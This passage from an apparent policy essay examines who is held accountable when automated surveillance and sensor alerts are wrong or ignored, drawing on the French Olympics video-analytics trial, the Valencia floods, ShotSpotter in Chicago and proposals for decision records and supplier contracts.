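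The data regulator, CNIL, could also inspect without waiting for complaints. Dumont and de La Gontrie report that it carried out six inspections during the Games and three afterwards, and generally found that the organisations had kept to the uses the law allowed. Its files were still open in February 2025. Such inspections can reveal that a camera is being used to detect something forbidden, but they are not designed to establish whether an operator was right to act on a particular alert.

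### A wrong alert

In the railway's part of the trial, an alert led to one formal offence report. The software flagged an unauthorised person entering a closed tunnel, the operator saw the intrusion on the live picture, and railway security officers went to the scene. The report names the operator who witnessed the offence and does not mention the software. The Comité d'évaluation explains this by saying that a human did make the detection.

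The explanation is partly reasonable, because the alert was correct, the operator saw the intruder, and entering the tunnel was an offence regardless of what made the operator look. But a court with only this report could not know that software was involved, and a defence lawyer would have no reason to ask for the alert log.

The omission could do harm if the alert were wrong. For example, software might report a weapon, and an officer might search the man on the screen and find drugs but no weapon. In many legal systems, the case against him could depend on whether the officer had a good enough reason to search. If the written report mentions only a suspicious movement, the defence may never learn that the suspicion began with software that can mistake people scratching their noses for gunmen, as it did in Cannes.

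Adding the alert's reference number to the form would solve most of this problem. Railways and police forces might object that lawyers would then argue about software in simple trespass cases. Some would, but a judge can quickly reject the argument when an operator saw the trespasser and the footage survives.

### A late warning in Valencia

On 29 October 2024, floods killed about 230 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. The regional government, not a city control room, was responsible for warning the public. The case is still one of the clearest recent examples of officials having to answer for a late alert, because timestamped readings and messages survived.

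The national weather agency had issued its highest warning before eight that morning. The Júcar river authority, a separate national body, ran the river gauges. One was on the Poyo ravine, a usually dry channel that runs towards densely populated suburbs south of the city of Valencia. Around noon the gauge showed 264 cubic metres a second, and the regional emergency centre alerted towns along the ravine. The flow then dropped, and at 16:13 the river authority reported by email that it was about 29 cubic metres a second.

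The authority's next email about the ravine came two and a half hours later, at 18:43, and gave the flow as 1,686. The gauge recorded 2,282 at 18:55 and then stopped transmitting. The regional government sent its warning to mobile phones at 20:11, 88 minutes after the second email. By then, water had been running through several towns for some time.

Regional officials blamed the gap between the emails. The river authority replied that its readings had been on a public website all afternoon and that the region was responsible for warning the population. Anyone could have watched the flow climb, but open data protects people only if somebody has a duty to watch it or software sends an alert when a reading passes a threshold. Falling readings in the early afternoon may also have made that ravine seem the lesser danger when officials were worried about a dam elsewhere.

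A judge in Catarroja, one of the flooded towns, opened a criminal investigation and in March 2025 placed the region's former interior minister and the minister's former deputy for emergencies under investigation. The judge wrote that the deaths had been avoidable and that the phone warning was late and its content wrong. She declined requests to investigate officials of the weather agency and the river authority, reasoning that the power to protect the population belonged to the region.

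Being under investigation does not mean someone is guilty. But the judge could ask particular people precise questions, because the law assigned responsibility for the warning and the records showed what information had reached them and when. The public website did not by itself make anyone answer, but it made it harder for officials to argue that nobody could have known.

### An ignored alert

A stored alert can be used against a city because liability often depends on what the city knew. A utility can say it had no reason to dig up a main that burst without warning. But if its own system flagged that section three weeks earlier and an operator closed the alert, the injured party has a dated record that the utility knew of a possible danger and did nothing.

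New York City faced a version of this problem long before sensors. People who trip on a broken pavement generally cannot win damages unless the city had written notice of the defect. In the 1980s, trial lawyers responded by having the pavements surveyed and sending the city maps of the defects, so that people who fell later could show it had notice. In 2024 the state's highest court held, in a case against the city of Albany, that reports made through an online complaints service could count as written notice. A court might treat an automatic alert differently because no resident wrote it, but a city would be unwise to rely on that.

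Liability gives officials a good reason to read their alerts, but it also pushes them to act on weak ones. If sending a crew costs $500 and a crew arriving in time prevents $10,000 of damage, sending one is worthwhile when the alert has more than a 5 per cent chance of being real. A manager worried about lawsuits and headlines might treat an ignored real alert as a $100,000 loss, and would then send a crew at anything above 0.5 per cent. With 100 alerts a week, each with a 1 per cent chance of being real, the city would spend $50,000 to prevent an average of $10,000 of damage, and the crews might be out on false alerts when a main actually burst.

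A city worried about blame can instead avoid leaving evidence. It can raise the threshold until doubtful readings no longer produce alerts, delete its logs as early as the law permits, or decline to buy the sensor. This is worse than excessive caution because it also removes the warning.

A written rule, approved by a named manager, would reduce both temptations by specifying which alerts staff may leave unaddressed, for how long and why. After an accident, investigators could then ask whether the rule was sensible given what the city knew when it adopted it. An operator who had followed the rule would have a defence, and the manager who approved it would have to justify it. Courts in some countries might still judge the single alert rather than the rule and find the city negligent, so a rule would reduce the pressure to overreact but not remove it.

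### The moral crumple zone

Without such a rule, the blame tends to fall on whoever last handled the alert. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, a person with limited control over a system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the system and its designers.

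One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the command to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and many accounts put the accident down to human error. The operators did make a serious mistake, but other people had designed the light and the alarms.

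The police officer on duty at the Cannes festival also had too many alerts to check and no say over the threshold. If an attacker had appeared in one of the unopened alerts, people would first have learned that a trained officer had it on the screen and did not look. The legal requirement for human control would have shifted even more of the blame onto that officer, as Green warned of such rules.

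An operator who ignores the one clear alert on a quiet night to watch a film still deserves the blame, and bad system design should not be an excuse. Blame does not always fall on the most junior person, either. The judge in Valencia focused on senior politicians because they had the power to order the warning, and the panel on Calgary's water main traced the failure to two decades of management decisions. Both inquiries had detailed records. Investigators who have only the operator's name and the time of the mistake will find it much harder to examine the decisions of people higher up.

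### What a decision record should contain

The record can greatly change the verdict, as an invented case shows. At 02:13, software flags a person on the tracks of a metro station. The operator dismisses the alert, and at 02:21 a train injures a trespasser.

| Record | Entry | What an outsider can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Intrusion, camera 14, 02:13:05 | The software detected the trespasser eight minutes before the accident |
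| Operator's action | Opened 02:15:40, dismissed 02:15:48, reason "staff" | The check took eight seconds |
| Data shown | Short clip, dark, nothing marking the person | The figure was hard to make out |
| Queue | 11 other alerts waiting | The alert waited more than two and a half minutes |
| Settings | Version 4.2 installed two days earlier, threshold unchanged | The new version may have caused the extra alerts |
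| Other information | No track work planned, but the work schedule was not on the screen | The operator could not easily check the guess |

A reader who saw only the first two rows would probably blame a careless operator. The other four raise questions for the supplier that changed the software, and for the managers who let the queue build up and did not put the work schedule on the screen. The operator may still share the blame, since eight seconds is a short time to spend checking a possible intruder.

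The French trial recorded several of these items. A decree required each organisation to log every alert and what staff did about it, and to keep for 12 months its logs of who had consulted the data, when and why. The systems stored each alert's date, time, camera and type of event, along with the detection zones and thresholds. RATP's trial system deleted its footage after 24 hours, the railway kept its footage for 14 days, and the police and Cannes kept theirs for up to 30. An investigator two months later could have learned that an operator had dismissed an alert, but would have had no footage to check whether the operator was right.

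Keeping all the footage for a year would solve this but seriously harm privacy. A better rule would save a short clip whenever an alert leads to a stop, an offence report, an accident or a complaint, and lock it so that only the person concerned, a regulator or a court can have it opened. The Comité d'évaluation stresses that video used in a prosecution needs a digital seal to prove that nobody has altered it, and a saved clip should have one too.

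A missed event is harder to reconstruct because it leaves no alert to look up. To reconstruct one, the city needs the raw readings, the time each one arrived and the settings in force at that moment. For flood and water sensors, these records take up little storage and reveal almost nothing about individuals. The city also needs a copy of the software that was running at the time. If the supplier has since replaced version 4.1 with version 4.2, running the readings through 4.2 will not show what 4.1 would have done.

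### Contracts and secrecy

Suppliers often hold the data for such a record, so the city's right to get the data depends on the contract. For example, officers at the Cannes film festival had no personal logs because the supplier had not provided for them, and the town had to correct this for later events. But Cannes did prevent the supplier from changing the software remotely without the town's knowledge. It barred the supplier's server from any outside communication, so the company's technicians had to come to Cannes to maintain it.

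A sound contract would let the city export every alert and setting, even after the contract ends, in a format it can read without the supplier's help. It would require the supplier to notify the city before any version change. It would also prohibit the supplier from overwriting an alert, so that a correction appears next to the original.

In 2020, Chicago prosecutors charged a man with murder partly because of a ShotSpotter gunshot alert, and he spent nearly a year in jail. His lawyers said that the software had first classified the sound as a firework, that a company employee had changed this to a gunshot, and that the company had later changed the address. They could raise these points only because a record of the earlier classification had survived. The company denied altering evidence for the police and said that its staff routinely review the software's classifications. When the defence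 asked the court to examine the method, prosecutors withdrew the alert as evidence, and in July 2021 the judge dismissed the case at the prosecutors' request.

Suppliers object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. The company behind the reoffending score in the Wisconsin sentencing case refused on this ground to reveal how it weighted each factor. The objection has some merit for source code and training data, which a competitor could copy. But an outsider can settle most questions about a single alert with the entries in the table and the software's error rates, none of which would help a competitor much. For the remaining questions, Amsterdam's standard purchasing terms for algorithms offer a workable compromise. They separate what the city may tell residents from technical details that only an auditor may examine, in confidence.

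Police forces also argue that publicity helps criminals, and sometimes it does. The Comité d'évaluation accepted that posters should not mark the exact cameras running the software, because people might damage or avoid them. A map of the zones the software ignores would help an intruder, but last month's number of false alerts and the rule for deciding which alerts to open first would not.

The police argument is weakest when the person asking is an official inspector who can keep a secret. Telling an inspector how long a company keeps its recordings would not help criminals. The New York City Department of Investigation still lists as rejected its 2022 requests for the data access and retention policies in the police's contracts with surveillance suppliers. The police may have promised their suppliers confidentiality. If so, the city should stop signing contracts that its inspector is not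 allowed to read.
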